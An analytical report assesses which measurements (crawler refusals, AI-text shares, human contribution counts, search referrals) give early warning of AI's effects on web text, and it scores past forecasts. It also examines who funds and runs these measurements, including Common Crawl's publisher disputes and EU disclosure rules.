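
No measurement of AI's effect on the web has passed a proper test as an early warning. Counts of new human writing come closest, because the number of new questions on Stack Overflow fell by 41% in the first full year after ChatGPT's release and kept falling. The best-known forecasts did worse. A claim that AI would produce 90% of online content by 2026 was far too high for text, and a forecast that good training text would run out around 2024 badly underestimated how much there was. Researchers also forecast how much text site owners would close to AI crawlers by April 2025, but nobody seems to have checked that forecast.

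### What a leading indicator has to do

A leading indicator must change early enough before the outcome for somebody to act. Whether a measurement qualifies depends on which outcome it is meant to predict. A fall in the number of questions on Stack Overflow could be an early warning that future models will know little about new software, but not that the supply of human text is shrinking, because the questions are part of that supply.

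A known mechanism should connect the indicator to the outcome. Refusals of AI crawlers and the amount of AI text both rose between 2023 and 2025, so either could have been used to predict the other. Without a known mechanism, there is no reason to expect the correlation to last.

People also have to measure the indicator the same way each time. Nieman Lab's count of news sites that refuse the Internet Archive may have risen partly because the reporters searched for more crawler names the second time. And nobody with an interest in the number should be able to change it easily. For example, an AI company could lower its crawl-to-referral ratio by making its links pass a referrer, without crawling fewer pages.

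### The forecast of refusals for April 2025

Longpre and colleagues fitted a time-series model to their monthly counts and used it to predict restrictions a year ahead. The model's name, SARIMA, stands for seasonal autoregressive integrated moving average. It works with changes instead of levels. If $y_t$ is the restricted share of tokens in month $t$, the version described in the paper first computes

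$$w_t = (y_t - y_{t-1}) - (y_{t-6} - y_{t-7}),$$

which is this month's change minus the change six months earlier. It then predicts $w_t$ from earlier values of $w$ and from its own earlier errors. If it finds no pattern in $w$, it expects each month to repeat the change of six months before. A rise of half a point in October would then lead it to forecast half a point for April.

| Restricted share | April 2024 | Forecast rise by April 2025 | Implied level |
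|---|---|---|---|
| robots.txt, all tokens | 5–7% | 2–4 points | 7–11% |
| robots.txt, head tokens | 20–33% | 7–11 points | 27–44% |
| Terms of service, all tokens | 45–55% | 6–10 points | 51–65% |

The model already allowed for a slowdown from the year before the forecast, when the restricted share of head tokens rose by at least 17 percentage points.

There are reasons to doubt the method. Software chose the model's settings by how well they fitted past data, with a penalty for complexity, and the paper describes no test on months held back from the fit. The appendix gives a six-month cycle as the general setting, but the coefficients it lists are for cycles of 2 months for C4, 6 for Dolma and 16 for RefinedWeb. Site owners have no obvious reason to refuse crawlers in cycles of any of these lengths. The model also had only nine months of data from after OpenAI announced GPTBot in August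 2023, and robots.txt restrictions were low before then.

Nobody appears to have repeated the count for April 2025 with the same domains and token weights, so the forecast has not been tested directly. The closest check on all tokens comes from Fan and colleagues, who lost 8% of FineWeb-Edu's tokens when they obeyed the robots.txt files of January 2025. Linear interpolation between the April 2024 figures and the forecast gives 6.5% to 10% for January 2025. This agreement is only weak evidence for the forecast, because FineWeb-Edu contains only educational pages and the two teams used different lists of crawlers. Nobody knows how much the same filter would have removed in April 2024. If it had removed 7%, for example, restrictions would have grown more slowly than forecast.

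Bouchaud and Ramaciotti provide a rough check on the head of C4, where domains that refused Common Crawl held 13.3% of the tokens in April 2024. They sampled FineWeb-Edu pages from the million most popular sites and looked up whether Common Crawl could still collect them. Over 20% of the tokens collected before 2024 came from pages that were closed to its crawler in August 2025. Refusals probably grew in between, but the samples differ, and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also counted closed pages on sites that close only some directories.

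The San Diego team's count of sites had levelled off by late 2024, which suggests less growth. But a few large publishers can close off a lot of text without changing the count much. Longpre and colleagues probably got the direction right, but the size of the rise is unknown.

The forecast for terms of service is even harder to score. Lawenda found that under 0.1% of sites had explicit opt-outs in their terms, but he counted sites instead of tokens and left out general bans on crawling.

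### Where the 90% claim came from

*Facing reality?* (2022), a report on deepfakes by Europol, the European Union's police agency, gives an estimate that as much as 90% of online content may be synthetic by 2026 and attributes it to unnamed experts. The only source it cites for the number is *Deepfakes*, a 2020 book by the broadcaster Nina Schick.

Schick's own statements from around that time were mostly about video. In *We need to talk about data*, she wrote that some experts expected 90% of online video to be synthetic within five to seven years, and acknowledged that this might be ambitious. She gave a later date in an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2021), *Nina Schick on disinformation and the rise of synthetic media*, where the forecast was up to 90% of audiovisual content by the end of the decade, which she called a "punchy stat". She spoke of all content only in an interview with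 Schaefer (2021), *The hope and peril of synthetic content*, and there she meant content that AI would generate "wholly or partially".

Europol's sentence is not limited to video and gives a single year, 2026. That year may come from counting five to seven years from 2020, which gives 2025 to 2027. When Axios cited the report in 2025, it also left out the words "as much as" and "may".

Some of the optimism came from people who sell the technology. In *The chaotic future of AI video is coming soon*, Riparbelli (2025) recalls predicting around 2020 that AI would generate 95% of internet content by 2025. He runs the AI video company Synthesia, which Schick praised in her interview with Wiblin and Harris just before she gave the 90% figure. Riparbelli may have been one of her experts, though neither of them says so in these sources.

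The 90% claim was wrong by a wide margin for text. The 2026 estimates range from a tenth of English-language pages to half of new English-language articles. The AI share of all pages can't rise above the AI share of new ones unless people rewrite or delete old pages, so the web wouldn't reach 90% if half of its new pages were AI-written. Nobody seems to have published a comparable estimate for video. Europol also counts media that AI has only "manipulated", which could produce a very high number if it included every photo improved by a phone's software.

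### Will the text run out?

In *Will we run out of ML data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) at the research organisation Epoch AI compared how much text AI developers use with how much exists. Use was growing far faster than the stock and would eventually catch up with it. They expected this to happen in 2024 for high-quality text, with 90% intervals that ended in 2025, and between 2032 and 2040 for low-quality text. They still put the chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the scaling of models by 2040 at only about 20%.

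The forecast of demand was good. The estimated stock of high-quality text was about 10 trillion tokens. The first language model on Epoch AI's list with a larger training set was Llama 3, which Meta trained on 15 trillion tokens and released in April 2024.

The mistake was underestimating the stock of high-quality text. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) explain in *Will we run out of data?* that they had counted only books, scientific papers and a limited amount of web text as high-quality. Other researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages can train a model better than such collections, which raised the estimate fivefold. Models can also learn from the same text several times without much harm, which raised it another two to five times. Together, these changes give 100 to 250 trillion tokens. The new estimate is 300 trillion, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000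 trillion.

The 2024 version gives an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032 for when developers will have used up the stock. The date depends heavily on how they train their models. Many train a small model on more text than would be most efficient for training, because small models are cheaper to run. At five times the efficient amount, developers would use up the stock by 2027, and at a hundred times they would have used it up by 2025.

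It is too early to judge this forecast, but the trend so far fits the early half of its range. Epoch AI estimates that language datasets grow 3.7-fold a year. Alibaba's Qwen3 used 36 trillion tokens in April 2025, and at that rate the largest dataset would reach 300 trillion by the end of 2026. But the largest dataset on the list grew only 2.4-fold between April 2024 and April 2025, and at that pace it would reach 300 trillion in autumn 2027. The list also has 150 trillion tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b but 23 trillion for the smaller gpt-oss model released the same day. The larger number may have been inferred from computing power, so it deserves little weight. Many developers don't publish the size of their datasets.

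The forecast is not very sensitive to refusals. If demand grows 3.7-fold a year, losing a tenth of the stock brings the date forward by $\ln(1/0.9)/\ln 3.7 \approx 0.08$ years, or one month, and losing half brings it forward by about six months. Refusals matter much more for fresh text and for particular subjects.

People also keep citing old forecasts after the forecasters revise them. According to Semafor's *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?*, Stanford's AI Index warned that companies could run out of text within months. Epoch AI was already planning a new paper estimating that the text would last another five or six years. A summary by The Living Library now gives the newer range, 2026 to 2032, as the date of "peak data".

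Even an accurate date for running out of human text wouldn't establish when models will stop improving. *Will we run out of data?* mentions training models with more parameters on the same data as one way to keep improving for a while. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) trains a model to turn human sources into new training text, and reports continued improvement when human text is limited. According to the Living Library summary, such text has not yet proved a full substitute for human text.

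### Why steep early growth misleads

Graphite's estimate of the AI share of new articles reached 35.9% a year after ChatGPT's release, according to Axios. The share later levelled off near 50%, whereas a straight-line projection of the first year's rise would have put it at 72% after two years and more than 100% after three.

A curve that levels off is a better choice for a share, but early data can't reveal where it will level off. The usual one is the logistic curve,

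$$s(t) = \frac{L}{1 + e^{-k(t-t_0)}},$$

where $L$ is the ceiling, $k$ the speed of growth and $t_0$ the midpoint. Early on, it is almost the same as $L e^{-kt_0}\,e^{kt}$, so the data determine $k$ and the product $L e^{-kt_0}$ but not $L$ itself. Take two invented curves that both start at 1% with $k = 6$ a year, one with a ceiling of 50% and the other with a ceiling of 90%. After three months they stand at 4.2% and 4.3%, a gap that no detector could measure. After a year they stand at 45% and 74%.

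Refusals of crawlers in the San Diego panel followed a similar path. In both cases a single event, the launch of a chatbot or the announcement of a crawler, probably set off a burst of decisions, most of them within a year or two. A model that assumes the burst will continue at the same rate will overestimate later change.

Forecasts can just as easily underestimate change. If the number of Stack Overflow questions had kept falling by 41% a year after 2023, users would have posted about 275,000 in 2025, more than twice the actual number. The AI share of all web pages has also grown faster since 2025 than before. So forecasters can't correct for errors by always assuming a slowdown.

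*Future of AI Models* (2025) measures how similar texts have become over the years, extends the upward trend, and predicts that AI models will collapse in about 2035, when similarity would reach 90%. That date depends on the assumption that models collapse at 90% similarity, and they may not collapse at all if developers keep their older data.

### The candidates compared

| Indicator | Mechanism | Lead time | Known error | Evidence of predictive success |
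|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-weighted restrictions | Developers that obey lose the text | Months to years, because datasets keep old copies | Platform defaults, misspelt rules, gaps in archives | Forecast for April 2025 unscored |
| Blocking of archives | Open datasets and the historical record lose the site | Almost none for new pages, years for lost history | Changing lists of crawler names, many sites under one owner | None for later harm |
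| AI share of new pages | New pages gradually change the stock | Months to years | Detectors that miss newer models, choice of pages | Leads the stock by arithmetic, no demonstrated link to accuracy |
| Search referrals | Publishers lose income and then write less | Probably a year or more | Choice of starting month, changing client base | None so far |
| Crawl-to-referral ratio | Publishers that get few visitors back refuse crawlers | Unknown | Apps and links that pass no referrer | None, and the published series began after the 2023 refusals |
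| New human contributions | People stop writing the text | None for supply, perhaps years for models' knowledge | Deleted posts, AI-written posts, older declines | Early fall continued at Stack Overflow, but not a general guide |

### Early warning for the data supply

The number of new human contributions is the best indicator for the data supply, even though its lead time is short. It measures the text itself, and at Stack Overflow a fall in the first year came before a much larger one. That result doesn't carry over to other sites, so each large source needs its own count. For example, a forecast for Reddit's advice communities based on Stack Overflow would have been a false alarm.

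Token-weighted restrictions come second. The mechanism is simple, but experiments by Fan and colleagues suggest that a rise in restrictions predicts a loss of text much better than it predicts a worse model. To check in another way whether text quality had fallen, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used the classifier that selects FineWeb-Edu to score 10,000 snippets from each FineWeb release since 2015. The share of tokens that passed as educational rose from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% afterwards. This is some evidence against a general decline, but it can't rule one out because the classifier may also rate fluent AI-written explanations as educational.

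Blocks on Common Crawl need a separate count because they remove text from datasets that researchers and small developers use. Some of these blocks are probably side effects, since robots.txt cannot distinguish archiving from AI training, as *terms.txt* points out. When domains studied by Longpre and colleagues refused another organisation on their list, they also refused Common Crawl in 83.4% of cases, but the Internet Archive in only 32.3%. Lawenda found a weaker link on ordinary sites. Among those with rules against AI crawlers, the share that also refused Common Crawl ranged from 18% of Hungarian sites to 53% of Polish sites, so a general count of refusals is a poor substitute for counting Common Crawl blocks.

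The AI share of new pages ranks next. As a matter of arithmetic, it changes before the AI share of all existing pages, and it indicates how much filtering developers will need, but it doesn't measure how much people write. Search referrals and the crawl-to-referral ratio come last. Their low ranking rests on reasoning alone, because nobody has tested whether either predicts how much text people publish. The collapse of Stack Overflow and the news sites' refusals of 2023 also probably had causes other than lost search visits.

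### Early warning for public harm

The indicators rank differently for harm to the public, and this ranking is based almost entirely on reasoning. For one such harm, the loss of the historical record, the most useful indicator is whether publishers block the Internet Archive. A publisher may block the Archive several years before the publisher's old pages disappear, which is long enough to arrange other copies.

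Search referrals are the best candidate for an early warning of a loss of original reporting, because a publisher with savings can lose visitors some time before it cuts staff. Zhao and Berman's hiring data mostly end too early to show whether cuts follow.

Tracking which sites refuse AI crawlers could give early warning of a different harm, a shift in what models learn about the news, because reliable sites refuse more often. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that outlets rated high for factual reporting supplied 0.46% of FineWeb's tokens in 2020 and 0.26% in 2025. Part of that decline may have come before 2023, when sites began refusing crawlers in large numbers, and a change in what Common Crawl collects could also have caused it. Figures for each year would show whether the decline followed the refusals.

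The AI share of new pages is a poor guide to what people read. When AI wrote about half of new articles in Graphite's older series, only 14% of articles ranking in Google Search were AI-written, according to Axios. The crawl-to-referral ratio is even less related to harm, since it can rise because a company crawls more, even if readers lose nothing.

### A backtest that could settle the ranking

In a backtest, researchers make a forecast using only the data available at a past date, then score it against what happened. The easiest one would complete the work of Longpre and colleagues. Researchers would code the robots.txt files of April 2025, using the same domains, token weights and list of organisations, and compare the result with the forecast of 7% to 11% of all tokens. The Wayback Machine may have no copy for sites that have since blocked it, and those sites are also more likely to refuse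 AI crawlers. Common Crawl keeps dated robots.txt files too, which could fill some of the gaps.

Comparing the indicators takes more work. Monthly totals for the whole web since 2023 contain only about three separate one-year forecasts, far too few to distinguish a good indicator from a lucky one. Researchers could instead follow several thousand sites. For each site $i$ and starting month $t$, they would forecast $y_{i,t+12}$, the logarithm of the number of new human-written pages a year later. One forecast, $\hat y^{0}$, would use only the site's past publishing. The other, $\hat y^{x}$, would add the indicator, such as the site's loss of search referrals. The ratio of their total errors is

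$$R = \frac{\sum_{i,t} \lvert y_{i,t+12} - \hat y^{x}_{i,t+12} \rvert}{\sum_{i,t} \lvert y_{i,t+12} - \hat y^{0}_{i,t+12} \rvert}.$$

An $R$ of 0.9 would mean the indicator cuts the error by a tenth, and an $R$ of 1 or more would mean it doesn't reduce the error.

Three precautions would make the result harder to dismiss. Researchers should fit the model on some owners' sites and test it on sites with different owners, because sites with the same owner aren't independent. They should repeat the exercise with start dates before ChatGPT's release, as Ibrahim and Zaki did for Reddit, to learn how often the indicator raises a false alarm. And they should choose the detector and define a new page in advance, so that nobody can pick the version that gives the best score.

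The archives hold enough data to backtest measurements of restrictions, the AI share of new pages and, on sites with public databases, human contributions. Testing search referrals would require Chartbeat or a similar company to share the history of individual sites. The crawl-to-referral ratio is too recent to test against the refusals of 2023. Public harm is the hardest to backtest because, before ChatGPT, nobody recorded how many false claims people read, and archived pages can't supply that number without visitor records.

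## Who runs these measurements, and who should?

Most of the records these backtests need exist because a company, a charity or a few academics chose to publish them, and none of those publishing them is obliged to continue. Advocates are already basing proposals on the results. In *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use*, Macpherson and Tumadóttir (2026) cite a measurable fall in the availability of online information and call for a new exchange between publishers and AI companies. They write for Public Knowledge, an American advocacy group, and Creative Commons, the non-profit behind the best-known open licences.

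### The present operators

| Operator | Who pays | What outsiders can get | Interest in the results | Prospects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl (non-profit) | Its founder's foundation, AI companies, other donors | Every snapshot, free | Some donors train models on the archive | Monthly snapshots, but few donors and a dispute with publishers |
| Internet Archive (non-profit) | Donations, grants, fees for archiving | Single pages, limited bulk access | No commercial interest | Running since 1996, but more news sites block it |
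| Data Provenance Initiative (academics) | Universities and research grants | Papers and methods | Members need web data for their own research | No regular schedule |
| Pew Research Center (research organisation) | Mainly The Pew Charitable Trusts | Reports and detailed methods | No commercial interest | Stable funding, no promise to repeat the study |
| IPTC (trade body) | Its members | Results and its list of crawlers | Many members are publishers | Continues while members want it |
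| Cloudflare (company) | Customers | Free charts, no raw logs | Sells tools that block and charge crawlers | Likely to continue, but definitions can change |
| Chartbeat and SimilarWeb (companies) | Subscribers | Selected figures, often through the press | Sell traffic data | Likely to continue, for customers first |
| Graphite (company) | Marketing clients | Results and a description of the method | Sells search marketing | Irregular |
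| Pangram (company) | Users of its detectors | One free model, newer ones for a fee | Sells AI detection | Likely to continue, but may withdraw old versions |

With few exceptions, the operators that share the most data have the least secure income, while those with steady customers share the least.

### Who pays for Common Crawl

Common Crawl's finances matter most, because at least three of the five main estimates of how much web text is AI-generated use its pages. Gil Elbaz, who had sold an earlier company to Google, founded it in 2007 to give everyone the kind of crawl data that only large search companies had. According to Card's *Financing Common Crawl*, Elbaz's foundation gave it about $4 million up to 2022, and the only other contributions were $155,000 from Microsoft.

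AI companies became major donors to Common Crawl in 2023. PPC Land's *Common Crawl defends archive practices amid deletion claims* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic gave $250,000 each that year. Together they matched the Elbaz foundation, which gave $500,000 according to Grantable's *Commoncrawl Foundation*, a summary of tax filings. The News/Media Alliance, a trade association of publishers, cites Common Crawl's tax return in its *Letter to Common Crawl* (2026) and states that over 60% of donations in 2024 came from AI companies, data brokers and donors close to them.

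The Alliance has an interest in a high number, but other records roughly support it. Grantable lists Common Crawl's 2024 revenue as about $1.5 million. The Elbaz foundation gave $500,000 of this, Stanford University $100,000 and a small foundation $10,000. The remaining $890,000 or so, about 59%, came from other sources.

Rich Skrenta, Common Crawl's executive director, described the AI donations as a "small fraction of our overall operating needs" in *Setting the Record Straight* (Skrenta, 2025). He could be right if he counts costs that others cover. *Common Crawl Foundation*, an entry in IIPC's directory of web archives, puts the collection at over nine petabytes and lists it in Amazon's sponsorship programme for open data. Assuming storage costs two cents per gigabyte a month, hosting the archive is worth about $2.2 million a year, and the donations that the Alliance objects to would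 be about a quarter of total support. But Amazon also trains language models, and counting its contribution as AI money would raise AI companies' share to more than four fifths.

Skrenta also wrote that no donor controls what Common Crawl collects or removes, and nothing in these records contradicts him. Losing donations is a clearer risk to continuity. The largest AI companies run their own crawlers and could stop donating at any time, which would leave a small organisation without most of its cash income. For now the series continues. Common Crawl's *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) describes the latest snapshot, which contains 2.2 billion pages from 34.2 million registered domains.

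### The dispute over publishers' articles

Publishers object mainly to what Common Crawl already holds. PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections* describes an investigation by Alex Reisner of *The Atlantic*, who reported in November 2025 that the archive contained millions of paywalled news articles. Skrenta replied that the crawler never logs in to a site or goes behind a paywall.

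Both accounts can be true. Some news sites send the full article to every visitor and rely on a script to hide it from people without a subscription. According to PPC Land's *News publishers target Common Crawl* (2026), Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run that script, so it stores the full text. Common Crawl hasn't broken into the sites, but articles that publishers charge for are still available for free in its archive.

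Common Crawl is harder to defend in the disagreement about deletion. The New York Times asked it to remove the paper's articles in July 2023, and the Danish Rights Alliance, which represents Danish publishers, made a similar request a year later. In December 2024 Common Crawl's lawyer told the Danish group that about half of its content had been removed. Reisner found articles from both still in the archive. Skrenta then said that Common Crawl cannot edit its stored files without breaking their integrity, so it keeps the addresses out of later crawls and hides them in its search tools and indexes. If so, the lawyer probably used "removed" to mean hidden, which is not how most publishers would have understood it.

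In April 2026 the News/Media Alliance asked Common Crawl to delete articles when publishers request it and to ban the use of its archive for AI. *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that another trade body, Digital Content Next, sent Common Crawl a cease-and-desist letter in June. Digital Content Next's lawyers argued that copyright law does not require owners to opt out. Skrenta declined to comment on that letter.

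These demands also affect anyone who measures the web. Researchers draw their samples from Common Crawl's index, so hiding a newspaper's addresses there removes it from samples of old snapshots as well as new ones. A researcher who sampled the 2021 web in 2024 and again in 2027 could get different results from what looks like the same data. Newspapers use less AI text than most sites, so losing them would probably raise estimates of AI text in recent years. Common Crawl could help researchers account for the missing pages by publishing a dated list of every address it hides.

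A ban on AI uses could also stop researchers from running AI detectors on the archive, unless the new terms made an exception for research. The Alliance did not ask for one in its letter.

### Weak points of the current arrangements

Academic studies often end when the paper comes out. Longpre ran the 2024 audit of training datasets with a few dozen researchers, according to 404 Media's *The Backlash Against AI Scraping Is Real and Measurable*, and nobody seems to have repeated the count, which would test the audit's forecast. The San Diego team's panel stops in October 2024. Universities and journals reward new findings more than repeat measurements, so this is unlikely to change without dedicated funding for them.

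Figures from one-off studies also keep circulating after they are corrected. In April 2026 PPC Land reported that publishers who blocked AI crawlers lost 23.1% of their monthly visits. The number probably comes from an early version of Zhao and Berman's study, whose estimate for large publishers is now about 7%. A maintained series would give readers one place to find the current estimate and see why it changed.

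Private data cause a different problem, because outsiders can compare published figures but can't recalculate them. Chartbeat's numbers reach the public through press articles that use different starting months and sometimes count Google Discover as search. Open tables make mistakes easier to find. For example, IPTC gives its sample as 504 publishers, but its table of how many crawlers each site blocks adds up to 509, a difference too small to matter.

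Several operators sell a remedy for the problem they measure. Cloudflare and TollBit sell tools against crawlers, and Pangram sells AI-text detectors, which are in more demand when people worry about AI text. IPTC earns nothing from crawlers, but it advises publishers on how to opt out and counts how many do. A conflict of interest doesn't show that a number is wrong. Pew used Pangram's software and got the lowest of the main estimates of AI text, and Graphite's estimate fell when it changed detectors. But readers who can't see the raw data can't tell whether a conflict of interest affected the result.

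### The Internet Archive's planned series

The study by Dolezal and colleagues may grow into the first continuous public measurement of AI text. Two of its four authors, Sawood Alam and Mark Graham, work at the Internet Archive. A third, Maty Bohacek of Stanford University, said the team was working with the Archive on a continuous tool, according to The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*. It is unclear whether the tool has launched. The published series ends in May 2025, so the team would first have to fill in the months since then.

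The Archive is well placed to do this because its staff can work on its stored pages without the download limits that outsiders face. But the series would have the same difficulty dating pages as the original study, and news sites that block the Archive would drop out. The study relied on a grant from Pangram for detection, and a monthly series would need a budget that doesn't.

### Who could take over

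Public statistical offices are the most likely to keep the measurements going. Many countries protect them by law from political interference, and they have long experience with confidential data and rules for announcing revisions. They could also obtain domain lists that registries don't publish. Lawenda's lists from Common Crawl covered only 13.4% of registered domains in Germany and 31.0% in Poland, so a random sample from the full registry would be a large improvement. He recommends that authorities monitoring AI opt-outs draw such samples and report platform defaults separately.

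The case against having national offices run these measurements is that they change their methods slowly, while companies release new crawlers and models every few weeks. The offices also have no natural responsibility for .com, where much of the web's English text is. Some people would distrust a government that decides which texts count as machine-written. These objections are much weaker for counts of robots.txt files, which involve little judgement, than for AI detection.

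Standards bodies such as the IETF can define shared terms, which would make counts of refusals easier to compare, but they are less suited to running the counts. Nottingham and Krishnan report that participants in the 2024 workshop on AI and crawling most often blamed distrust on the lack of any way to monitor compliance. They then agreed to leave audit and transparency mechanisms out of the first round of standards work. The participants included staff of OpenAI, Google, Meta and several publishers, and a process that needs their agreement is a poor way to check whether they keep their promises.

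A research consortium could bring together the people who built the existing methods, run several detectors side by side and publish everything. The Reuters Institute's yearly survey shows that academics can maintain a series when someone keeps paying. The estimate by He, Ardi and colleagues for running Pangram works out at about seven cents a page, so checking 20,000 pages a month would cost less than $20,000 a year and most of the budget would go on staff. The main weakness is funding, because research grants usually last a few years and a useful series has to last decades. A consortium that filled the gap with money from AI companies would raise the same doubts as Common Crawl does.

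Consortium members would also need access to the pages. Longpre told 404 Media that robots.txt gives site owners no easy way to allow academic crawlers while blocking commercial ones, so researchers get blocked along with the companies.

The archives could run these measurements themselves. They already hold the pages, and Common Crawl and the Internet Archive have each operated for more than 15 years. They also know which requests failed and why, which outside researchers usually have to guess. But an archive can't collect pages from sites that refuse it, and refusals are one of the things to measure. Both archives are also in conflict with publishers over access, so publishers would have reason to doubt their figures on refusals.

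Dividing the work is probably best. A consortium with long-term money from several foundations and public funders could run the measurement series, the archives could store the pages and report failed requests, and statistical offices could draw samples from national registries. None of them could get access to the logs of search engines and AI companies without legal powers.

### What European law can add

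The European Union's Digital Services Act offers the most direct route to search logs. Under Article 40, platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must give approved researchers access to internal data for research on "systemic risks". Since October 2025, researchers have been able to apply to a national regulator for this access. The company can ask for changes if the request would expose trade secrets or create a security problem.

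Google Search falls under this rule. An approved team could ask for a random sample of searches that records whether an AI Overview appeared and whether the user clicked on a link to another site. That would do much to settle the dispute between Google and publishers about lost visits, at least for Europe. The researchers would have to argue that lost visits threaten media freedom and pluralism, which the law lists among the risks, and a regulator might disagree. The researchers also couldn't publish the raw data, so only other approved researchers could check the result. The rule doesn't apply to Cloudflare, Chartbeat or AI companies without a large enough platform.

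The EU's AI Act requires disclosure about training, the step outsiders can see least. Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of what they trained on, using a template the European Commission issued in July 2025. For text collected by their own crawlers, they must give the crawlers' names, the collection period and the top 10% of domains by amount of content. Smaller companies can list fewer domains. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

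Researchers could compare these lists with archived robots.txt files to find sites that refused a crawler before the collection began. A match would justify asking the developer about it but wouldn't prove a violation, because the site may have sold a licence. The summaries don't show how much text came from each domain, so they can't replace measurements of token share. If a developer got a publisher's articles through Common Crawl, the summary may list only the dataset's name.

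The third lever is the list of opt-out signals that developers must respect, which the Commission had not published nine months after its consultation closed in January 2026. Its contents will affect opt-out statistics as well as the law. In every country Lawenda studied, more than 93% of opt-outs relied mainly on robots.txt rules for named crawlers or on Content-Signal lines, while the specialised protocol TDMRep accounted for at most 1.73%. If the list left out Content-Signal, most Czech opt-outs might lose their legal effect without any owner changing a setting. The courts have also not settled whether a refusal that a platform preselects counts as the owner's decision.

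### A minimum specification

Whoever runs the measurements, the errors found so far suggest five requirements.

1. Publish the sampling frame, meaning the list from which the sample comes, along with the probability that each site or page had of entering the sample. Visokay and colleagues did this for Common Crawl. A yearly random sample from at least one national registry would show how much the frame misses and whether the gap is growing.

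2. Keep refusing sites in the denominator. Suppose a tracker reaches 950 sites, and 150 of them shut out its crawler. Of the 800 others, 240 refuse AI training, or 30%. If the robots.txt files of the 150 show that 130 of them refuse it too, the true figure is 370 of 950, or 39%. The tracker can read those files even when it can't read the pages. For the share of AI text, where it would need the pages themselves, it should publish the range of possible values instead.

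3. Calibrate every detector on pages from before 2022. To measure a false positive rate $\alpha$ to within a margin $m$, with 95% confidence, a team needs about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,\alpha(1-\alpha)}{m^2}$$

 independent pages. For a rate of 1% and a margin of 0.2 points, that is about 9,500. Taking one page per site avoids counting the same template many times. Old pages can't reveal how many AI texts a detector misses, so the team also needs a fresh set of texts from current models at each release.

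4. Overlap the old and new instruments at each change. For text, stored pages make this quick. For lists of crawlers, it can count refusals with the old list and the new one. Traffic measurements have no such archive, so the old and new software have to run side by side. A year would cover the seasons and at least some of the swings that news events cause.

5. Release the raw data. Copyright may prevent a team from publishing the text of the pages, but it can publish each page's address, the snapshot it came from, a digital fingerprint of the exact text, the detector's score and the reason for every failed request. With these, another team could repeat the calculation, test a newer detector on the same pages and notice if an archive has since hidden some of them. Companies that can't release individual visits could let an independent auditor recompute their totals and publish the definitions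 they use, including what counts as search.
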